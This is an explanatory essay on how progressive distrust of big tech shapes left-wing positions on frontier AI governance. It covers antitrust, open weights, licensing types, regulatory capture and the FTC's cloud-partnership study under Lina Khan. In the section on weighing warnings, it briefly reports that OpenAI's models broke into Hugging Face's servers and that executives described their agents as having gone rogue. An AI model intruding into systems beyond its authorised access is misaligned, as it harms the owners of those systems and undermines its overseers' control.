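# Progressive distrust of large companies and left positions on frontier AI governance

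## Who the left is in this debate, and the policies in dispute

Many people on the political left expect large technology companies to shape artificial intelligence, and the laws that govern it, to their own advantage. This expectation is a prior, meaning a belief they hold before they look at any particular proposal and that evidence can later strengthen or weaken. The anti-corporate prior has led to demands for antitrust action, public ownership, stronger rights for workers and bans on some uses of AI.

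The same distrust of large companies has led to very different positions on the most powerful AI models. In July 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust and consumer-protection law, told start-up founders that models anyone can download could free them from the whims of "closed developers and cloud gatekeepers" (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks). Their bill would also require federal approval of other advanced systems before companies may deploy them, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). In his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban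 Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

Khan and Sanders had much the same companies in mind, but the two policies affect access to a model in opposite ways. Publishing a model makes it available to anyone with the computers to run it, while an approval rule lets a government hold it back until officials accept that it is safe. The policies can still coexist, since a developer could publish a model after officials approve it.

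### Four strands of the left

Khan comes from the antimonopoly strand, whose members want law to shape markets and limit private power as well as punish companies that overcharge. In *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes governing AI companies with lessons from the regulation of railroads, telecommunications and utilities. Much of the legal detail comes from Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, treat antitrust law as one of several tools for dealing with the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopoly.

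Unions make up the labour strand. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for worker input when companies research, develop and deploy AI, and in collective bargaining. Unions are often concerned first with the employer that buys an AI system, and second with the developer that built it.

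The civil-rights and AI-ethics strand grew out of research on the harm AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the like. One of its best-known figures, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She left in a dispute over a paper she had written with the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Quartz reported that Gebru believes Google pushed her out for working on the paper. A year after leaving, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to counter large technology companies' influence on AI, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021).

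The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, belongs to the same strand but is critical of some of its language. It argued in 2025 that the most prominent stories about AI risk are about either bias as a technical problem or existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It considers both often remote from people's material lives, and wants campaigners to talk about wages, prices, electricity bills and public services.

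Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who both call themselves democratic socialists, ask who owns AI and who decides how fast it advances. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He and Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed to halt construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, until Congress passes national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists their reasons, which range from privacy, civil rights and utility prices to "the future of humanity". Nine Democrats cosponsored the House version when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from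 the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

These strands share members, allies and much of their language. In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched a "People's AI Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI policy. The AI Now Institute's list of the coalition's members includes Gebru's institute, the Open Markets Institute, the Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and dozens of others signed a 2026 letter to Congress about AI at work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, added its signature after the organisers had delivered the letter, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

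Coalition texts contain what every signatory can accept, which is usually less than each one wants. Neither the launch statement of the People's AI Action Plan nor the workers' letter mentions licensing frontier models or releasing their weights, so neither should be read as "the left's position" on those questions. No single strand of the left can supply that position either. AI Now, for example, criticizes the existential-risk narratives that a Sanders bill relies on.

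People outside the left also distrust AI companies. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that progressives, unions and faith groups joined Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, in backing a declaration of 34 principles for AI. One of its five themes was avoiding concentrated power. Tran's *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) divides the wider debate into accelerationists, who want minimal oversight; "safetyists", who fear catastrophe and want to slow development; and sceptics, who think bias, fraud and corporate concentration are more pressing than hypothetical superintelligence. The sceptics' proposals for antitrust, consumer protection and bias audits closely resemble what the antimonopoly and civil-rights strands of the left want. Sanders has also taken a safetyist position. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American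 politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

### The AI stack, from chip to application

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of well-funded developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025), the market for models tends towards concentration because few firms control enough training data and computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman report that even in 2023, Meta used about $25 million worth of chips to train a single model, LLaMA-65B.

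People in the industry call the supply chain behind each model the AI stack. Narechania and Sitaraman divide it into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. They include data in the model layer, though it is a separate layer in other accounts.

A difficult request to Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones, depends on all of these layers. ASML, a Dutch firm at the bottom layer, is the world's only maker of the equipment that prints the smallest chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses that equipment to make processors that Nvidia, an American company, designs. Google installs Nvidia's processors in its data centres and rents out their computing power, which is the cloud layer. Those machines run a model that Apple built with the technology behind Gemini, Google's own family of models, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes. Siri is the application,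 the only part that the phone's owner sees. According to The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google’s AI and Nvidia’s chips* (2026), the phone handles easy requests itself, and moderately complex ones go to Apple's own servers.

Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, still relies on a direct competitor at two layers of the stack for its hardest tasks, reportedly paying about $1 billion a year. Smaller firms have less choice. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 estimates that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for graphics processors used in AI, and Tran puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Competition is stronger among applications. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman worries mainly about companies that use a strong position low in the stack to favour their own products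 higher up.

A policy can target any of these layers. Policies on releasing weights and approving advanced models apply to the model layer, while a moratorium on data centres applies to the cloud layer.

### Open weights, open source and paid access

A developer makes a model by feeding data to a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

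Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request to the company and receives an answer. The customer never has a copy of the model, so the company can raise the price, replace the model or close the account.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's settings. Others can download them, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The developer cannot switch off those copies or take them back, even if someone later finds a problem with the model. Running a large model still costs money, and many users rent computers from the same cloud companies.

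Open source is a stricter idea that comes from ordinary software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and an open-source program lets anyone read, change and share it. Weights are a poor equivalent because they are the product of training and reveal little about how the developer made the model. To rebuild a model, an outsider would also need the training code and the data, or at least a full account of the data. Developers who publish weights usually withhold some of this. For such reasons, Khan said that the definition of "open source" did not apply neatly to AI, and that the FTC used the term "open-weights models" instead. Narechania and Sitaraman also describe a gradient of openness, with many steps between closed and open.

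The terms of use also vary. A developer can publish weights but forbid certain uses, and Khan warned of terms that stop others from using a model to compete seriously. Lawyers call such terms a "licence" too, but they are a private agreement between a developer and its users, not a government permit.

### Four things called licensing

Government licensing is a requirement to get official permission before developing or releasing certain AI models. In debate, the word "licensing" covers at least four arrangements, which differ in what officials examine and whether they can refuse permission.

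Under a company licence, officials assess the developer's security, its procedures and perhaps the competence of its managers. A developer that passes may build and sell models without seeking permission for each one, much as a bank with a charter may make loans, and officials can suspend the licence if the company breaks the conditions. Model approval, or product approval, requires the company to show that each model is safe before selling it, as a drug company does with a new medicine, even if its earlier models have a good record. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach to advanced systems short of superintelligence.

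Officials could instead require a permit from anyone who wanted to run or rent more than a set amount of computing power, as the United States does for buyers of explosives. The check would come before training, and it would cover even a university or foreign company that had no plans to sell a model. Registration is the mildest of the four policies. A developer tells the government that it is building or releasing a model, and may have to hand over test results. Officials can fine a developer that fails to register, but they can't block the model. American lobbyists register with Congress on similar terms.

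Bans and moratoriums fall outside all of these because they offer no permit to apply for. The Sanders–Casar bill combines the types. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development, and, once a new federal agency has written its rules, require approval for models.

Loose use of the word "licensing" hides disagreement. Tran, for instance, lists "licensing schemes for frontier models" among the safetyists' demands without specifying whether the company or the model would need the licence. Two people can both support "licensing" even if one wants a register and the other wants a veto over every release. The difference is large for open weights, because a developer that only has to register can still publish its model, while one that needs approval may have to keep it private.

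Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator or write its own rules. Even without bribery, officials may depend on companies for technical knowledge, recruit staff from them and hope to work for them later, while the companies can afford to lobby on every detail of a rule that most voters will never read. Sitaraman describes powerful firms that try to skew markets and government in their favour and to prevent regulation. Capture can produce weak rules or none. The Economic Policy Institute makes this complaint in its letter, which applies the phrase "corporate capture" to the Trump administration's attempt to block state AI laws. Capture can also produce strict rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. Left-wing critics who distrust licensing usually have this kind of rule in mind.

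## What distrust of large companies implies for policy, and what it leaves open

Left-wing critics who expect a licensing law to protect established companies are applying a wider set of beliefs about how companies behave. The anti-corporate prior is easier to assess in parts, because the evidence for some parts is better than for others. Its holders usually make four claims:

- companies put profit before safety when the two conflict;
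- self-regulation fails;
- companies that ask for regulation want rules that suit them;
- once a few companies dominate a new market, their position is hard to undo.

A person can accept some of these four claims without accepting them all. For example, an economist might agree that companies neglect safety but still expect new competitors to displace today's leaders within a few years.

### The social-media precedent

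People who start out distrusting large companies most often cite the history of social media as evidence. Khan (2023), then FTC chair, recalled in her New York Times essay *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* that Facebook and Google won their users in the mid-2000s with free services, then made money by tracking them and collecting their personal data. The companies bought or shut out firms that threatened them, and a handful of companies came to dominate. Khan blamed policy choices for this outcome, which she called "not inevitable".

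She feared a repeat in AI, where the few companies that controlled computing power and data could use them to exclude rivals. She also worried about fraud, collusion over prices, discrimination and the use of private data in training, but did not mention human extinction.

Khan also gave two examples of governments reducing a dominant company's power. Under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped to create the American software industry. The government also made AT&T open its patents to other firms. Such work can be slow. The legal battle with IBM lasted 13 years and involved nearly 1,000 witnesses (Bove, 2023, *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*).

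Politicians have drawn the same lesson from social media. Tech Policy Press' *To Move Forward with AI* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to do better on AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the old failure directly affects AI, because developers train models on data from social media and data brokers, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. The United States never dealt with the problems in those markets, so AI companies have inherited them.

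Social media is useful evidence about surveillance and market power, but a much weaker guide to whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon or act against its developer's wishes. Even on surveillance the comparison is inexact, because social-media companies earned their money from advertising, while AI developers also sell subscriptions and API access and so have less need to track people. That could change, since Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* predicts that AI services that rely on advertisers will face the same pressure to spy on users. It cites a Consumer Reports finding that more than 2,200 companies track each Facebook user on Facebook's behalf.

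### Profit, promises and requests for regulation

A company can put profit before safety even if nobody in charge is unusually greedy, because competition may punish careful companies. Lina Khan made this argument in September 2026. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reported that she cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision against competition in which firms lose business unless they copy a rival's objectionable practice. An AI developer that delays a model for more tests runs a similar risk.

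The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), written with the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), lists cases in which companies cut their AI ethics teams, ignored internal alarms and released chatbots that confidently stated falsehoods. These cases show that companies sometimes sacrifice safety, but not how often, because products that companies quietly hold back rarely make the news.

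There is more direct evidence on self-regulation. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct against those commitments, and the results ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The commitments were often vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies. The wide range of scores does not fit the claim that self-regulation always fails. A low score may also mean that a company did the work but published little about it. The study better supports the narrower complaint that outsiders cannot tell which promises a company has kept unless someone monitors it.

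That complaint also applies to later promises. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews. Trump described it as "morally" binding. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Khan called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and compared the accord with social-media companies' promises a decade earlier.

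Companies have also asked for binding rules, and their critics are just as suspicious of those requests. Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, noticed in 2023 that OpenAI always limited its requests for regulation to artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. West thought that companies backed such rules to prevent bolder ones. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that Gebru called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture" in October 2026.

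West's observation also has an innocent explanation, since a company that sincerely feared only the most powerful future models would propose a threshold above its current products too. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, gave better evidence in 2018 when he said that a large company like his "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) repeated the remark. The remark shows that executives understand how compliance costs can protect them, but not that this is why they ask for regulation.

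### Distrust of companies, technology and government

Distrust of AI companies is different from hostility to technology. Khan's 2023 essay described a realistic conversation with a computer as "exciting and unsettling" and hoped that America would remain the home of world-leading technology. West was less enthusiastic and objected to treating every technical advance as social progress. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called the dispute "a fight about power, not progress". People who distrust AI companies want to know who controls a technology and who profits from it, and they can ask this even about a technology they like.

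Distrust of large companies also doesn't require doubt that AI works, since a powerful system gives its owner more influence than a useless one. Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, argued that large companies should not write their own rules precisely because AI's effects on society could be "monumental." The Zero Trust framework similarly cited executives' own warnings of extinction to argue that the stakes are too high to rely on the companies' benevolence. Still, distrust of a company's advertising can lead to doubt about its product. The framework would make companies prove that their systems work as advertised, because so many claims in the market are exaggerated.

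Free-market critics share the worry about capture. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason used Zuckerberg's remark to argue that regulation would hurt consumers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* answered Khan's essay by accusing her agency of trying to insert itself into every corner of the economy. These critics distrust the state at least as much as they distrust companies. Their position has a long history. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, points out that Adam Smith favoured markets even though he thought merchants' interests were often opposed to the public's. On this view, competition disciplines selfish companies better than officials can. Most of the left wants rules as well as competition, provided that the companies don't write the rules.

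### How distrust changes the weight of a warning

A listener who hears a warning from an interested party should ask how much more likely the party would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, uses that ratio to calculate how much the warning should change the listener's belief. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) applies this reasoning to courts and notes that testimony from a discredited source has little or no effect on what the judge or jury believes.

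In an illustrative example, two people both think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI is dangerously capable. AI executives then warn that it is. Both people think such a warning is 80% likely if the danger is real. If the danger is not real, the trusting listener thinks a warning is only 20% likely, while the distrustful listener thinks it is 70% likely, because a warning also advertises a powerful product.

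Each listener multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. For the trusting listener the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so odds of 1 to 4 become even and the probability rises from 20% to 50%. For the distrustful listener the ratio is 80 to 70, or about 1.14, so the probability rises only from 20% to about 22%.

Suppose an accident then embarrasses the company, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If both people think such an accident is 50% likely if the danger is real and 5% likely if it is not, each should multiply their odds that the danger is real by ten. The trusting listener moves to about 91% and the distrustful one to about 74%. Distrusting a company is a reason to discount what it says, but not to discount evidence that damages it.

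Distrust also weakens reassurance. If the executives had given no warning, the trusting listener's estimate would have dropped from 20% to about 6%, and the distrustful listener's only to about 14%. A person who consistently distrusts companies can therefore end up more worried than one who trusts them.

In practice the two might also disagree about the accident, because the distrustful listener could blame carelessness rather than the model's abilities. Khan said in October 2026 that executives were describing their AI agents as having gone rogue, while reports suggested that the companies had been "very much on notice" about such behaviour. If those reports are right, an accident is evidence of negligence as well as of capability.

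It also matters who gives the warning. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies had to speak out before Congress regulated the industry. An engineer who publicly criticises an employer may lose their job, so someone who distrusts the company has less reason to discount the engineer's warning than the chief executive's.

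### Trust in the state and belief in dangerous AI

Khan and Alvaro Bedoya both served on the FTC and are suspicious of large technology companies. Wright reported that they responded differently to the alarm about AI on the same Sunday in September 2026. Khan wrote that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products. Bedoya dismissed the companies' talk of extinction as a "hyperbolic strawman", which he thought they were using to justify a cartel while open models threatened their business.

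Distrust of large companies cannot settle policy by itself. Someone who holds this view still has to judge whether the state will write and enforce rules honestly and competently, and whether AI is dangerously capable or soon will be. The table sets out policies they might favour, depending on their answers.

| | AI is dangerously capable | AI is not dangerously capable |
|---|---|---|
| The state deserves trust | Government approval of models, or public ownership of developers; limits on open weights | Antitrust, public options, labour and civil-rights rules; open weights as a source of competition |
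| The state does not deserve trust | Bans and moratoriums that leave officials little discretion; lawsuits against developers | Open weights, union bargaining and private lawsuits; opposition to licences |

People who fear both dangerous AI and the government are in the hardest position. A flat ban gives officials fewer decisions to trade for favours than an approval system does, but somebody still has to enforce it. People who distrust the government but see little danger in AI can welcome open weights with few reservations, because releasing the weights puts a model beyond the control of any company or official.

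People's actual positions could contradict these predictions. A politician who feared dangerous AI, trusted regulators and still wanted no limits on open weights would be a counterexample. The table also leaves out other motives. Someone who sees no danger in AI might support a moratorium on data centres because of electricity bills.

Few people trust or distrust every part of the state equally. In October 2026 Khan urged Congress to legislate on AI, as it had on railroads, medicines and nuclear power. In the same interview she advised viewers to take the Trump administration's investigations of AI companies "with a huge grain of salt", because the FTC's chair had said that the president decides what the agency does. The AI Now Institute also wants strong laws, but in 2025 it accused the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk, of using AI to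 dismantle public services and centralise power.

The Zero Trust framework proposed rules that were meant to be enforceable by a weak regulator. It called for "bright-line rules", plain prohibitions that require few judgement calls, on practices such as predictive policing and social scoring. It would also make companies prove that their systems are not harmful, so that an understaffed agency would not have to prove that they are. Ben Winters of EPIC, who co-wrote it, told CyberScoop that the aim was to flip the premise that companies can regulate themselves. This position falls between the two rows of the table because it gives the state a lot of power but officials fairly little discretion.

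Studies of how distrust affects support for regulation give the table mixed support. An earlier theory held that people who distrust others want more regulation even when they think officials are corrupt, because they expect unregulated business to be worse. Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, used surveys of at least 100,000 people in 37 countries and found that the effect of distrusting others depended on how much confidence people had in the state and in large companies, which fits the table. But Czeglédi compared countries and found that confidence in companies affected the demand for regulation, while trust in government did not.

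Czeglédi suspects a "nirvana fallacy", in which people compare real markets with an ideal government and ignore the ways regulators fail. If so, many people who distrust companies never ask whether the state would do better. More charitably, they may have asked and decided that they prefer a poor regulator to none.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, about AI in December 2025. Respondents who saw AI as a greater risk to society were more likely to support regulation. Trust in technology companies, trust in government and political ideology had no significant effect on that support. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, and favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-leaning people would more strongly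 prefer rules made by governments to rules made by companies, but ideology made no difference to that preference.

The survey results suggest that beliefs about danger matter more to the public than beliefs about the state, and that the left's distinctive suspicions may be common mainly among activists, politicians and researchers. But the survey questions were about risk in general, and the proposals did not mention licences or open weights. The table is therefore more useful for working out how arguments fit together than for predicting what most voters want.

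### Where suspicion misleads, and where it is reasonable

The most serious objection to the prior is that it can become impossible to disprove. If a company opposes regulation, critics can say that it is protecting its profits, and if it supports regulation, that it is trying to capture the regulator. They can also dismiss its warnings as advertising and its reassurances as a cover-up. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) examines how people get into this state by judging a source partly by what they already believe, then using the sources they have accepted to confirm those beliefs. When they listen to only some of the available testimony, they can end up trusting only sources that agree with them, even if they update by Bayes' rule at every step.

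The worked example gives a similar result if a very distrustful listener thinks a warning is 90% likely when there is no danger and 80% likely when there is. Hearing the warning would lower the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 20% to about 18%, and further warnings could lower it more. The best protection against this is to decide in advance what would count in a company's favour, such as supporting a rule that costs it more than its rivals and continuing to obey the rule when that becomes expensive. Someone open to such evidence would also distinguish between a company that scored 83% on its White House commitments and one that scored 13%.

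Critics also object that a proposal's supporters are a poor guide to its merits, because a selfish company may back a rule that protects the public and a sincere campaigner may back one that harms it. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) accepts that AI executives may have self-serving reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

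*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models rated the same argument differently depending on its supposed author. This evidence comes from models rather than people, but it shows how easily a source can affect the assessment of an argument. In separate conversations, one model endorsed both judging an argument regardless of who makes it and taking the source into account. The concern raised in the paper is that an opinion about the source will affect the score given to the argument itself.

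Both of the model's principles are reasonable, but they apply to different things. When an executive says that an unreleased model can design a virus, outsiders usually can't check, so it is fair to ask what the company would gain from the claim. If the same executive argues that tests before release would catch such a model, anyone can examine the reasoning, and the company's motives matter much less. Independent inspectors with access to the model could also settle many of the factual claims, but only if the company lets them in or a government can force it to.

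## Antitrust: Lina Khan's FTC and the case against concentrated AI markets

In January 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over documents for a study of whether companies that sell computing power were gaining influence over companies that build AI models. The agency can issue such orders without accusing a company of wrongdoing.

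American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and mergers that are likely to reduce competition. It also forbids a dominant company from keeping its monopoly by shutting out rivals, although a company may lawfully dominate a market by selling a better product. Antimonopoly writers want regulators to enforce this law, but many doubt it is enough for AI.

### How control of one layer spreads to others

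Khan explained her concern to the economist Paul Krugman in a July 2026 interview, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026). Some markets tip quickly towards one company, often because a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The winner then controls something that companies in other markets need, and can use it to decide who succeeds there.

Narechania and Sitaraman describe how a market for models could come to be dominated by one developer. The first model to attract many users gives its developer data on what those users ask and how they respond. The developer uses the data to improve the model, which attracts more users, and competitors that start later lack such data.

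Suppose a start-up sells an app that drafts contracts. It rents space in a large company's cloud and pays to use the same company's model. If the large company launches its own contract app, it can favour that app by charging the start-up more, giving its own staff early access to better versions of the model or, in the extreme case, cutting the start-up off.

It could also tie the new app to a product that customers already need. Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into its Office software, and Narechania and Sitaraman ask whether a rival word processor could still compete without a similar assistant. A small company might have to build or buy products at several layers of the stack to enter the market at one.

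A company can compete with its customers more cheaply by copying their products. Several firms have complained that Amazon's cloud division copied their products and sold its own versions. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund a start-up, and venture capitalists call the area around a dominant company's business the "kill zone".

The start-up could try to leave, but cloud companies charge "egress fees" for moving data out, sign customers to multi-year contracts, and use systems that need specially trained staff. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the top 50 public software companies could gain about $100 billion in market value by running their own computers. Most stay with the cloud companies anyway because moving is expensive and difficult.

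Finally, the large company might buy the start-up before it becomes a threat, or hire its most important people. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the chief executive of an AI start-up for a senior job as part of a deal with the start-up.

Companies can extend their control down the stack as well as up. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, while Nvidia has started selling cloud services. These moves can increase competition in the layer a company enters while making it harder for newcomers that work in only one layer to compete.

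Khan also told Krugman that companies selling computing power may not want AI models to use less of it. She had written about this in a February 2025 New York Times essay, *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones but ran much more efficiently.

Suppose a cloud company earns a 30% margin on computing, and answering a thousand questions takes $10 worth of computing with one model and $4 worth with another. The company earns $3 from the first model and $1.20 from the second, so it earns more from the efficient model only if people ask it more than two and a half times as many questions.

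The incentive is much weaker when computing power is scarce, because the cloud company can rent other customers the chips that an efficient model frees up. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that they could not meet demand for AI computing. Khan's argument therefore fits a market with idle data centres better than the market of 2024. She raised it as a question about incentives and did not claim that any company had deliberately made a model wasteful.

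### What the FTC did about AI under Khan

Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025. She told Krugman that the agency began by working out what made up each layer of the stack and where a gatekeeper might emerge. Market participants, she said, complained about both Nvidia and the large cloud companies. The FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists earlier studies of the cloud market by the Dutch and Japanese governments, both from 2022.

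The FTC's main work on AI competition was its study of three partnerships in which the largest cloud companies had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for general research. They published their results in January 2025 as *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The table gives the sums public by then.

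| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The investors got much of the money back as payment for computing, which the staff called "circular spending". Google's partner had promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had reportedly invested. Such a deal reduces the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

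The investors also gained influence. At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and another effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

The FTC staff found that moving to another cloud could be slow as well as expensive. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon and Google offer their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that writes software for those chips also has to switch chips if it changes clouds.

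All three cloud companies build models that may compete with their partners' products. They also run marketplaces offering many developers' models, and at least one based business decisions on data about how often customers chose its own models over others'. One document referred to the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research.

Smaller developers had trouble getting chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but could not sign long contracts. This shows a shortage, but not that the partnerships caused it, since demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

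The study did not lead to a lawsuit, a fine or an order to change any of the deals. The staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law, and that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. Khan was less cautious in the FTC's announcement, where she said that partnerships like these "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of things they need.

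Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the staff report but objected to its discussion of possible future effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because staff had spent less than a year studying three partnerships. His doubts about the evidence were reasonable. OpenAI has since signed large computing contracts with Oracle and Amazon, so its dependence on Microsoft has fallen without any antitrust order.

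In July 2024 Khan also issued a joint statement on competition in AI with the US Justice Department, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission. According to the FTC, the statement named fair dealing, interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together) and choice as principles that would generally help competition. It created no new rules, and each authority kept its own powers and made its own decisions.

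Enforcing existing law produced more concrete results. Khan told Krugman the FTC wanted companies to know that privacy, fraud and competition laws already applied to AI. The agency warned that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms of service to train models on customers' emails or documents. It also looked at fraudsters who clone a grandchild's voice to ask for money. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over charges that it had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa voice assistant and used them to improve its software.

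The FTC later reversed some of this work. In September 2024 it acted against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Ferguson, who dissented, became chair in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to check whether its earlier investigations and orders held back AI, and in December the agency set aside its order against Rytr.

Official suspicion of large technology companies continued after the change of government. In his statement on the partnerships, Ferguson asked the FTC to make sure that these companies did not control AI innovators "to blunt any potential competitive threats". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs predicted closer scrutiny of the AI sector in *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (January 2025). Khan complained of favouritism, telling Krugman that powerful companies with connections to the White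 House could "basically pay their way out of legal accountability".

### Why Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in advance

Antitrust lawsuits begin only after a company has done something wrong, and they can take years, as IBM's did. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, but the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The case supports Narechania and Sitaraman's complaint that antitrust is slow, but it also shows that new technology can threaten a monopoly before a court imposes remedies.

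Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the courts have also made these cases hard to win. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to ruin a rival must show that the company would probably recover its losses later. In 2004 the Supreme Court was sceptical that a monopolist must share an "essential facility", such as a network that nobody else can afford to build. Injured companies could sue for themselves, but they may be afraid to upset a supplier they depend on.

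Narechania and Sitaraman also cite the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, its makers are powerful enough to resist. They argue that the AI industry's structure changes more slowly than its models. Chips and data centres will remain expensive whatever the next model can do, so lawmakers already know enough to write rules for the companies that own them.

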